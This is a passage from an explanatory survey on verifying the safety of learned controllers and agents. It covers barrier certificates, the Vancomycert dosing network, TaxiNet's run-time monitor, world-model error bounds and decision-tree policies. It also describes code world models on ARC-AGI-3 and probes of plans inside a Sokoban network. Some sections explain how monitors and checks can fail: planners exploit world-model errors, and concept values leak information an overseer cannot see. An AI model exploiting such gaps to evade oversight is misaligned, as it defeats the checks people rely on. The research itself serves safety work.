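Automatic solvers proved all but the last, which contains a cosine and was too hard for them to prove within 30 seconds. The language model then wrote a proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean rejected two attempts and accepted the third, which shows that W rises at a rate of at least 0.3 on the circle. The guarantee doesn't depend on the language model being right, because a wrong certificate or proof would fail the check.

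Cao and colleagues verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems in this way. The automatic solvers alone failed on 22 of those 81. A single proposal without feedback succeeded on 60 per cent of the problems. Most of the problems are small. Only seven of the 80 systems that the team collected from earlier research have five or more state variables. Cao and colleagues attribute this to researchers choosing problems that their solvers could handle.

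### How large a system can be certified

The number of state variables usually limits these methods more than the size of the network. Vertovec and colleagues extended bound propagation from a network's output to its rate of change, which the barrier condition requires. Their program applies branch-and-bound to regions of the state space. On two problems it was over 300 times as fast as dReal, a general-purpose solver. It also verified a certificate network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while dReal timed out on the same problem.

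All the systems have between two and four state variables, but the work needed to verify them still varied greatly. Two of the certificate networks each had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, yet the program verified one in 1.7 seconds, using 1,432 regions, and the other in 36 minutes, using three million.

Some systems have a structure that removes the need to cover the state space so finely. A system is *monotone* if raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. In a simple model of motorway traffic, for example, more cars now never lead to fewer cars later. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour use this property in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) when the unsafe states are those in which some quantity is too high. They also design the certificate network so that B never falls when a state variable rises.

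They then divide the state space into boxes. Let a be the corner of a box where every variable is lowest, and b the corner where every variable is highest. If we ignore disturbances, the program checks one statement for each box: if B(a) ≤ 0, then B(F(b)) ≤ 0. This covers every state x in the box. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(a) ≤ 0 too, because a is no higher than x. The check then gives B(F(b)) ≤ 0, and F(x) is no higher than F(b), so B(F(x)) ≤ 0. The program therefore needs only two corners of each box, although a box in 1,000 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners. The calculation for the robot in the aisle used the same shortcut by checking only the largest offset with the largest push.

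The table gives some of Alavi and colleagues' results. A query means asking a simulator for the state that follows a chosen one.

| System | State variables | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting populations (a Lotka–Volterra model) | 2,000 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Oscillators connected like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |
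| Ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |

Fossil 2.0, a tool based on the learner-verifier loop, certified a two-variable population model in 47.5 seconds but could not finish a three-variable one in 12 hours. The monotone method needed 6.2 seconds for three variables and 10.1 seconds for 100.

Many robots are not monotone, however. For example, a robot that is further to the right turns more sharply to the left, so raising one number lowers another. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but every system they tested was already monotone. Their method requires an exact simulator and prior knowledge that the system is monotone, but not equations for the system.

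### A drug-dosing network

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) shows how to guarantee safety for unlimited time by dividing the work between two kinds of verifier. The system chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons chooses a dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, L, however many doses the patient receives.

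Sirman and colleagues treat the body as a single container. A dose D adds the following concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

V is the volume of the container, and kₐ and kₑ describe how quickly the body absorbs and removes the drug. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is proportional to the dose D, so it equals mD, where m is a fixed number for each patient. With illustrative values of kₐ = 1 and kₑ = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, a 1,000-milligram dose adds at most about 15.5 milligrams per litre, reached after 2.6 hours.

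The network then has to satisfy only one property, which Sirman and colleagues call ψ. If f(c) is the dose it chooses at concentration c, then

c + m·f(c) ≤ L for every c between 0 and L.

The peak concentration from the new dose must not exceed the difference between the limit and the current concentration. If the limit in the example were 40 milligrams per litre and the current concentration 20, the largest permitted dose would be about 1,290 milligrams. The property doesn't involve time or curves, so Marabou, a neural network verifier, can check it.

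A separate proof in Rocq, another proof-checking program, shows dose by dose that ψ is enough. Suppose that the concentration has stayed within the limit until the next dose is due, and is now c. The time between doses is at least as long as the time to a peak, so all earlier doses are past their peaks and what remains of them can only decline. The new dose adds at most m·f(c). The total is therefore at most c + m·f(c) until the following dose, and ψ ensures that this sum is within the limit. The same argument then applies to the following dose. According to Sirman and colleagues, reachability tools could not have given this result because their errors build up over successive steps.

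Both halves come from one specification written in the language Vehicle, which translates it for Marabou and Rocq. This reduces the risk that the two tools check different properties. However, Rocq accepts Marabou's answer without a proof, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the guarantee. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not assess how well it treats them, and a network that prescribed almost nothing would also satisfy ψ.

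The model of the patient leaves larger gaps. Its formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses that the system has given. Any drug already in the blood affects the first dose but is then left out, although the same argument could probably cover it, because its concentration only falls. The equation also describes a swallowed dose. Doctors normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip, because the gut absorbs very little of it, so a hospital would need a new model and a new proof.

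### Keeping the certificate separate from the controller

Replacing the network in Vancomycert would take much less work, because the Rocq proof holds for any function that satisfies ψ. Developers would only have to check the new network against ψ. The proof also covers patients with different values of kₐ, kₑ and V, and developers only have to repeat the Marabou check for each set of values. VerSAILLE, an earlier system that Sirman and colleagues describe, works in a similar way. It starts from a set of permitted actions that someone has already proved safe and derives a property from it. The proof then covers any network that has this property. Its developers tried VerSAILLE on aircraft collision avoidance.

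Barrier certificates save work in the same way, because only the condition about single steps involves the controller. After retraining a controller, a developer can keep the old certificate and recheck only that condition. If the check fails, the new controller may still be safe but need a different certificate.

With a control barrier function, the verifier needs only the function, the equations of motion and the limits on the actions. It does not analyse the controller, so the controller can be a network of any size, provided that something restricts it to safe actions while it runs.

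## What is gained by separating perception, world model and planner?

Separating perception, world model and planner lets engineers prove something about each part, combine the results, and later replace one part without redoing the proofs for the others. For an agent that uses a camera, the main benefit is that most of the proof no longer has to deal with images. Engineers must still show that the perception part meets its guarantees and that the world model is accurate enough, and these are the hardest steps.

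### Combining proofs of parts

An *assume-guarantee contract* is a promise that a component behaves in a stated way if its inputs meet stated conditions. Take the warehouse robot in its aisle again, where the floor pushes it sideways by up to five centimetres per step and the marked zones begin one metre from the centre line. The earlier calculation let the robot correct a tenth of its true offset. A real robot can only correct the offset that its perception part reports, which differs from the truth by some error eₖ:

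xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 0.1(xₖ + eₖ) + dₖ = 0.9xₖ − 0.1eₖ + dₖ.

If the error never exceeds E metres, the robot stays within 10(0.05 + 0.1E) = 0.5 + E metres of the centre line. The planner's contract therefore guarantees safety for any perception error below half a metre. If the perception team can show that the error stays below ten centimetres, the robot stays within 0.6 metres of the line. If the team later installs a different camera or network, the planner's proof still holds as long as the new error is below half a metre.

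Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, state the general rule. Let M₁ be the controller and the vehicle's motion, M₂ the camera and its network, A an assumption about what M₂ reports, and P the safety property:

- M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds.
- M₂ always satisfies A.
- Therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

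Two contracts can depend on each other without making the argument circular if each relies only on what has already happened. Suppose the camera is accurate to ten centimetres only while the robot is within 0.8 metres of the line. The robot starts within 0.6 metres, so the first estimate is accurate. That keeps the next position within 0.6 metres too, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

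Engineers describe the perception network with a *perception contract*, which gives the range of estimates the network might output in each situation. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) sets out two requirements. The range must include the real network's output, at least in some part of the environment, and the vehicle must stay safe whichever estimate in the range it receives. Researchers have used such contracts to prove that a camera-guided car stays in its lane. However, they built the contracts from data, so the evidence that the contracts meet the first requirement is only as reliable as the sample of images.

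### TaxiNet: what was proved and what was estimated

TaxiNet is a 24-layer neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A controller then chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right. Boeing supplied two safety properties: the aircraft must never stray more than eight metres from the line, and it must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

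Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked that the controller was safe when every estimate was correct. They then removed the camera and the network from the model and allowed the estimates to take any value. A program worked backwards from the unsafe states to calculate the *weakest assumption*, which rules out only the sequences of estimates that could lead to a violation. In the simplest version, with three bands for position and three for heading, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had seven. With 101 position bands, the model had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

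The assumption allows harmless mistakes. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and points more than about 12 degrees further right, so it must turn left at once. The network can wrongly place the aircraft near the line, as long as it gets the heading right, because the controller will still turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable in this case.

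This establishes the first line of the rule. Păsăreanu and colleagues call the second line infeasible to prove, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely. Instead, they check the assumption with a run-time monitor, which stops the system when the network's estimates violate it. With the monitor in place, a verification program confirmed both safety properties. However, the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

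The monitor receives only the estimates. In effect, it calculates the aircraft's position from its starting point and the commands since then, and rejects any estimate that would produce a dangerous command at that position. The guarantee therefore relies on the simplified model of the aircraft's motion, in which a gust of wind never moves the aircraft into another band.

A companion paper, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), calculates how likely a violation is without such a monitor. It replaces the camera and network with a table of error rates measured on 11,108 images. For example, the network was correct for 67.5 per cent of images when the aircraft pointed straight ahead, but for only 51.6 per cent when it pointed right. A program combines these rates with the model of the controller and aircraft to calculate the probability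 of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. A larger network does not make this calculation harder, because the size of the table depends only on the number of possible estimates.

The calculation is exact, but its rates are estimates that apply only if the images are representative and conditions don't change. The model also treats the errors at each step as independent, whereas glare that misleads the network in one frame will probably mislead it in the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to allow for sampling error with confidence intervals, but could not calculate them beyond four steps within two hours. When calculating these intervals, they left out any kind of error that never occurred in their images.

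In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25 per cent of bright images and 53.87 per cent of dark ones. Over 40 steps, starting from a nearly ideal position, the calculated probability of straying too far was at most 3.0 per cent in bright light and 55.1 per cent in the dark. Pooling the images gave 30.7 per cent, which greatly overstates the risk in bright light and understates it in the dark.

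Watson and colleagues also give a rule for combining stretches of driving. Suppose that each stretch, bright or dark, fails with probability at most ε if a certain condition holds at its start, and that the condition holds again at the end of any stretch that doesn't fail. Then the probability of at least one failure in k stretches, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The rule doesn't require knowing in advance when the light will change, but it does require having measured the network in every kind of light that occurs.

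Other researchers are trying to check whether such measurements still apply after deployment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses a range for each probability instead of a single number, verifies the resulting model, and then tests it in the environment where the system will run. *ScenicProver* (2025) combines proofs of some components with tests of others. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that contracts still need a stronger theory when components are right only with some probability, and warns against merging proofs, statistics and field observations into one confidence score.

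### How an error in the world model limits the guarantee

Many modular agents check a plan by running it in their world model. Small errors in this model add up over the steps of a plan, just as they do in a verifier's model of the environment.

The usual measure of the error at one step is the *total variation distance*. If the model predicts the next state s with probability q(s) and the real probability is p(s), the distance is

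TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|,

summed over all states. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. Suppose the distance is at most ε for every state and action, and let Dₜ be the distance between the predicted and real distributions after t steps. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that errors add up at most linearly. One more step cannot increase the difference that already exists, and it adds at most ε of its own:

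Dₜ ≤ Dₜ₋₁ + ε, so D_H ≤ Hε after H steps.

A violation can happen at any step, not just the last, so we can add a state called "has violated" that the system never leaves once it enters. The probability of being in that state after H steps is the probability that a violation has happened by then, so the model's estimate of that probability is off by at most Hε.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, a plan that never fails in the model can fail up to 10 per cent of the time in reality. The real failure rate can come close to this bound. If the model omits a 0.001 chance per step that a wheel slips and the robot slides into the zone, the real probability of a violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent.

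Longer plans therefore need much more accurate models. To keep the total error of an H-step plan below ε′, the error per step must be below ε′/H. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) calculates that an agent learning such a model by counting the outcomes of its actions must try every action in every state a number of times that grows with (H/ε′)². Doubling the length of the plan therefore quadruples the data needed. For 100 steps and a total error of 5 per cent, (H/ε′)² is four million, which is then multiplied by the number of states.

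The bound can also be useless when the model's errors are small. If the model predicts an exact position and is always wrong by one millimetre, the two distributions don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1. Small, steady errors like this are better treated as disturbances measured in metres, as in the calculations for the robot in the aisle.

### Planners that find the model's mistakes

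The bound holds only if the world model's error is at most ε for every state and action. Developers usually know only the average error on recorded data, and that average can be misleading once a planner chooses the routes. Suppose the robot's planner picks the shortest clear route out of 1,000, and the world model wrongly shows one route through the zone as clear. If that route is the shortest, the planner picks it every time, even though the model is wrong about only 0.1 per cent of the routes.

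*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how planning with a learned world model can fail. Developers typically train the model on recordings of expert behaviour, but the planner searches for any actions that improve its score, even if they are unlike anything an expert did. The search can lead to states that were rare or absent in training, where the model predicts poorly, and small errors then accumulate over the plan. One remedy is to repeatedly add the planner's trajectories to the training data and retrain the model.

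Planners that sample many action sequences and keep the best can exploit a world model's errors, though they are sometimes thought to be less prone to this. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested two common planners of this type on publicly released world models. Both sometimes chose plans that succeeded only because of the model's errors, and the world models could not detect such plans. A check that uses the same world model as the planner is therefore weak evidence that a plan is safe.

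### Interfaces whose meaning drifts

An outsider can interpret a modular agent only if the values passed between its parts mean what their labels suggest. Training the parts together can undermine this. The best evidence comes from *concept-based models*, image classifiers that first estimate named concepts and then make a decision from them.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that these networks often pack extra information about the input into the concept values because this improves accuracy. The final decision then depends partly on information that an overseer cannot see in the labels. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a network stores the name of a basketball team in the value for "young" to recognise men. Such leakage doesn't reduce performance, so ordinary tests miss it. A better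 test is to give the final stage only concepts that should be irrelevant to the task and see whether it still does well.

Joint training could change the robot's position estimate in the same way. The last digit might come to signal that a person is nearby, while the estimate remains accurate to ten centimetres. The proof about the planner would still hold, because it covers every error below half a metre. But if an engineer replaced the perception part with a more accurate one, the hidden signal would disappear, and the robot might start to behave differently around people.

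MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, is a more extreme case. It has a separate encoder, world model and planner, but its internal states have no fixed meaning. As *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) explains, training penalises errors in the predicted rewards, position values and move choices. It does not require the predicted internal state to match the one the encoder would produce from the next real observation. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) compared the internal states with the real ones on small problems and found that MuZero had strongly warped the original space.

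An engineer therefore cannot write "the robot never enters the zone" as a condition on these states. A second network could translate them into positions, but that network would then have to be trusted too. The model may also be unreliable for plans unlike those it was trained on. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) shows experimentally that MuZero's model predicts poorly for unfamiliar ways of playing. MuZero still plays well, partly because its search favours moves its policy already rates as likely, for which the model is more accurate. In a world model written as a program, the variables have names and definitions, so an engineer can write safety conditions on them.

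### Limiting the damage from a faulty part

Separation can also keep a fault in one part from affecting a particular property of the whole system. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, tested this on an agent that manages a simulated portfolio of ten assets and contains no language model. One part estimates the state of the market, a controller sets the level of risk, and a generator produces 512 scenarios for the next month. A solver then chooses the portfolio under fixed limits, such as a maximum of 25 per cent in any one asset. The adaptive parts cannot change these limits, which belong to a trusted validator.

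Alzahrani randomised the controller's settings, falsified the market estimates, and installed a hostile controller that tried to trade as much as possible. Under all three attacks, every portfolio passed a check against the limits. This falls short of a proof because it covers only five simulated runs per attack and the check took place afterwards. The agent also trims and rescales the solver's answer before using it, so the mathematical record of the solver's work doesn't certify the final portfolio. Alzahrani did not test attacks on the validator.

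Meeting the limits also doesn't show that a portfolio is a good one. The agent has a separate gate that rejects unrealistic scenarios. Alzahrani found that with the gate bypassed, the largest loss from a peak was 9.9 per cent, the smallest in the comparison, so someone looking only at the results would not have noticed that a safeguard was missing.

A robot would benefit less from this arrangement. The limits on a portfolio concern the action itself, which the solver knows exactly, but whether a path crosses the marked zone depends on the robot's position, which the solver knows only from an estimate. If an attacker shifts that estimate by two metres, even a perfect solver will keep the robot out of the wrong patch of floor. Attackers can do this through any interface that carries such estimates.

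### What interfaces cost, and how carmakers divide

Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that every readable interface loses information. A list of objects might record a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is looking at her phone, and a planner that receives only the list cannot recover this. They also argue that training each part separately can improve that part's test scores without improving the driving.

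Evidence from outside driving supports both points. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting a classifier's final stage to the named concepts can substantially reduce its accuracy. In Alzahrani's agent, the scenario generator preserved only 29 per cent of the difference in average returns between good markets and crises, even when it received the true state of the market. Replacing the generator's output with samples from the right periods of history raised the ratio of return to risk from 0.47 to 1.14. But the modular design also made it possible to find this loss, by replacing one part at a time with a perfect substitute.

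The main self-driving companies have chosen different compromises. In December 2025, Waymo described its system as a large model trained as a whole, whose parts exchange learned features that people cannot read. The model also outputs objects and road features in readable form, and a separate layer checks the proposed path. Mobileye keeps more structure, with one perception system for cameras, another for radar and laser scanners, and explicit mathematical rules for safe distances. Nvidia's system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, announced in January 2026, runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional safety stack. Wayve relies most heavily on a single network that drives from sensor data without detailed maps.

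The companies also offer different kinds of evidence. Waymo reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025. This is strong evidence about the service, but it cannot show how much the readable outputs contribute, because the cars also have detailed maps, several kinds of sensors and remote staff. Wayve points to successful drives in cities where its network had not trained. These show that the network adapts well but provide little evidence about rare accidents. Nvidia and Mobileye appeal to redundancy. If two independent systems each miss a hazard once in 10,000 hours, both miss it at the same time far less often. This reasoning fails when one cause, such as heavy snow, affects both systems.

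## Can an agent's policy or plan be made readable?

Developers can make a policy readable by replacing its network with a short list of rules, but on harder tasks the list becomes too long to read or the agent performs worse. They can also have an agent write its world model as a program, or they can search a trained network for a plan it computes internally. "Readable" can mean that a person can follow the policy or plan, that a program can check it against a specification, or that it is what actually causes the agent's behaviour.

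An agent can be readable in some of these ways but not others. Suppose the warehouse robot displays its planned route on a screen. A dispatcher can understand the route, and a program can check whether it crosses the marked zone. But if a separate network drives the wheels without using the route, neither reading the route nor checking it reveals where the robot will go.

### Replacing a network with a decision tree

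A *decision tree* chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the robot less than half a metre from the zone?" Each answer leads either to another question or to a *leaf*, which names an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that builds a tree to imitate a trained network:

1. Run the network, recording the states it meets and the action it takes in each.
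2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Run the tree and record the states it meets. Label each one with the action the network would have taken, and add it to the examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and keep the best tree.

The third step is needed because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in states the network never visited. An older method, DAgger, already worked this way. VIPER also gives each state s a weight, so that the tree is most accurate where mistakes cost most:

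w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a).

V(s) is the total reward the network expects from state s, and Q(s, a) is the total it expects if it takes action a first and then carries on as usual. Suppose the robot expects a reward of 10. On open floor, even the worst action might reduce this only to 9.9, so the state's weight is the difference, 0.1. At the edge of the zone, the worst action might reduce it to 0, so the weight is 10. VIPER samples the state at the edge 100 times as often when it fits the tree.

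On the video game Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves) that won every point in 50 test games. DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to play as well. Both trees received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not screen pixels. A camera-guided robot using such a tree would still need a perception network, which would be unreadable.

A program can easily check a decision tree because each leaf covers a simple box of states and assigns them all one action. A verifier can prove a rule about single decisions by checking the leaves one by one. The Pong tree has 385 leaves, while an ACAS Xu network can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

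Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a 31-node decision tree never misses the ball throughout a game of Pong. They had no model of how the ball moves in the real game, so they wrote a simplified version. They then only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The tree had played perfectly in 50 tests, but the verifier found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

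Because the tree was small, the researchers could find the faulty decision and correct it by adding one question at the top. The verifier then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The original network did not make this mistake, although nobody knows whether it makes others. A tree is a new policy with its own faults, and a proof about it applies to the agent only if the tree replaces the network.

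### Trees that are too large to read

Bastani and colleagues also built a tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. It scored 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. If such a tree is evenly balanced, each decision takes about 13 questions, so a person could trace any one decision in a minute or two. But nobody could read all 4,879 leaves and judge whether the robot is safe. A program could still go through them all, and the tree alone controls the robot's behaviour.

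*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) measures separately how hard it is to work out one action and how hard it is to read the whole policy. A very deep tree can be harder to read as a whole than a compact network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER for letting trees grow without regard to whether people can follow them.

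Limiting a decision tree's size can greatly reduce its performance. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) turned networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table gives some of their average scores.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming (three-part robot) | 355 | 355 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
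| Walking on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Running (half-cheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The trees did about as well as the networks on simple tasks and better on landing, perhaps because the network had learned behaviour that did not generalise. On walking and running, the trees scored about half as much as the networks, and 1,024 leaves are still far too many for most people to read. Ringer and Tokic then removed branches step by step, which shrank the pole-balancing tree to six leaves without reducing its performance. They did not test whether people understand the smaller trees better.

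Some of the performance loss comes from training the tree to imitate a network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree copied from a network performs poorly if no tree can approximate that network well, even though a different tree might solve the task. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise finds that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

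### Policies written as programs

A *programmatic policy* is a policy written as source code, and it can contain formulas as well as yes-or-no questions. Kohler and colleagues give an example for a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth to gain speed. With x as its position and v as its velocity, the program calculates three scores:

- Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
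- Do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The program then takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, this mostly means pushing the car in the direction it is already moving. This program is readable in all three senses, but a formula with hundreds of terms would be much harder to interpret.

Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 small policies, including trees, formulas and small networks, by imitating existing networks. They wrote out samples of these policies as plain programs to compare how readable they were. The policies almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks. On average, they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games, even though the Atari policies received lists of objects instead of images. Among the small policies, networks tended to do best on simple control tasks and trees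 on Atari games.

### An agent that writes its world model as code

A readable world model can be useful even when the policy is a large network. Two studies from July 2026 tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games played on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal. Its score, out of 100, depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time.

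Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, built an agent in which a language model writes a Python program for each game. The program has four required functions:

- One constructs the starting state from the first image of a level.
- One calculates the next state after an action.
- One draws the image that the state should produce, and can leave uncertain squares blank.
- One decides whether the level is still in progress, completed or lost.

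Tycho checks the program by replaying the recorded actions in it and comparing each predicted image with the one the game produced. A mismatch shows the language model which rule to repair. Tycho then uses the program to search for a plan, a sequence of actions that completes the level. It stores the image expected after each step and stops recommending the plan if the game produces a different one. In one painting game, the program reproduced all 38 recorded changes, and Tycho used it to find a 13-action solution to the next level that worked on the first attempt.

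An engineer could add a safety condition such as "never enter a red square" and have the search reject any plan that breaks it. But the program constrains the agent only if the agent uses it. Lehmann and colleagues compared four arrangements on 25 games, using the language model Claude Opus 4.8. In the last two, a separate "builder" writes the program. The final column gives the share of testable predictions that matched the game.

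| Who maintains the program | Score | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1 | – |
| The acting model, when it chooses | 85.4 | 13.9% |
| A builder, when the acting model asks | 88.5 | 16.2% |
| A builder, automatically after a failed check | 83.1 | 88.1% |

The most accurate programs did not produce the best play. Each arrangement was run only once, and the differences among the three that used programs could easily depend on the choice of games. Still, the agent with the highest score had a program that was usually wrong, so much of its success must have come from reasoning outside the program.

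In that run, the agent took 10,354 actions. The builder recommended an action 68 times, and the acting model followed 35 of these exactly. The count understates the program's influence, because one recommendation can begin a long plan. With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent followed 634 of 644 recommendations and scored 100. Lehmann and colleagues note that even this does not prove that the program caused those actions, because the acting model saw the same evidence and might have chosen them anyway.

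Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether writing a program helps an agent. One version of the agent was required to keep only a written description of the game, though it could still run short scripts. Another also had to maintain a program. With GPT-5.5, adding the program lowered the score at both levels of reasoning effort, from 58.9 to 51.2 and from 72.5 to 69.7. A fuller version, which also simplified its program and checked it by replay, scored highest in every comparison but used roughly two to three times as much compute as the description-only version.

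At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels with either method, scoring 96.0 with the description and 98.8 with the fuller version. The games were public before the model's release, so it may have seen them in training. If capable agents can do this well without a program, developers who want one for safety will have to require it and spend the resources to produce it.

They would also have to make the agent act on it. One way is for the harness to carry out only actions from a plan found in the program, and to stop as soon as the game differs from the prediction. Rodionov supplied a tool that does this but never mentioned it in the instructions.

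### Why replay cannot confirm an untested prediction

Replay shows that a program agrees with the past, but many different programs can do so. One game in the Tycho study displays the remaining moves as a bar of 64 squares. If the player starts with M moves, the bar has the following length after n moves, rounded to a whole number:

64 × (M − n)/M.

The bar shrinks from 64 squares to 63 after the first move. This fits every M from 43 to 127, so 85 programs that differ in when the moves run out would all pass the replay check. A second move shortens the bar to 61 squares and leaves nine possible values of M, from 43 to 51.

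In a later level of the same game, the program had reproduced everything seen so far. It predicted that the player could safely enter a square occupied by a moving patrol because the patrol would move away. The player did survive, but only because the contact destroyed the patrol. If contact had been fatal to the player, the agent would have found out by losing. The language model added the rule that contact destroys the patrol, and the repaired program matched all 168 recorded changes and found a 12-action route that completed the level.

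This is a serious weakness for safety, because a careful agent's records contain few accidents. In the comparison of arrangements, the agents lost 22 attempts while their programs were running, and the programs predicted none of these losses. A warehouse robot that has only driven on dry floors would have the same problem. A program that ignores water and one that doubles the braking distance on wet floors would both pass every replay.

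A program can also have the wrong goal even when it gets the rules right. In another game, Tycho repeatedly reproduced the observed movements exactly but guessed the objective from pictures on the screen. It reached one supposed goal after another and used 314 actions without completing a level.

### Finding a plan inside a trained network

Some networks compute plans even though they have no explicit world model. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

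Bush and colleagues trained *probes*, simple formulas that predict something about the agent from these numbers. One probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off a given square, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes did much better than similar ones given only the picture of the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving, as one would expect if the network were improving its plan.

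A probe can succeed by picking up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing the network's numbers would change the route taken. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 200 with a similar choice of routes for a box. In each level, they altered the numbers to mark the short route as "never" and the start of the long one as planned. The agent then solved 90 to 99 per cent of the walking levels and 56 to 81 per cent of the box levels by the long route, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of similar size had this effect in at most 34 per cent of levels.

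These levels were handmade and simple. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied hard puzzles in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). A box probe could predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Changing the network's internal values to alter the planned push redirected the box in 49 per cent of cases. This rose to 83 per cent when the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted a case as a success if they could redirect the box in any direction that did not trap it. When they stopped interfering, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

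The probe for the agent's own steps shows that the numbers a probe uses can predict an agent's behaviour while having little effect on it. The probe scored 72 out of 100 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, compared with 86 for the box probe, but changing the numbers it used redirected the agent in only 7 per cent of cases. A monitor built on this probe would often forecast the agent's path correctly, but an engineer could rarely use it to change that path.

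A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explained part of the difference. The researchers inspected all 96 sets of numbers, or channels, and found that 59 store planned routes directly. The earlier probes had also drawn on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. The researchers could not interpret 21 channels, so their account of the network is incomplete.

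Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the network builds a route. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cuts back those that run into walls. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects first, not because it calculates the lengths. The researchers used this to make the network take a longer route, a weakness that the displayed plan alone would not have revealed.

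A monitor could use such a plan to warn many moves ahead that a box is heading for a forbidden square, although the warning would sometimes be wrong and the plan might change. Sokoban is also an unusually favourable case. The network has only about 1.3 million parameters, and its internal values line up with the squares of the board, so the researchers knew where to look.

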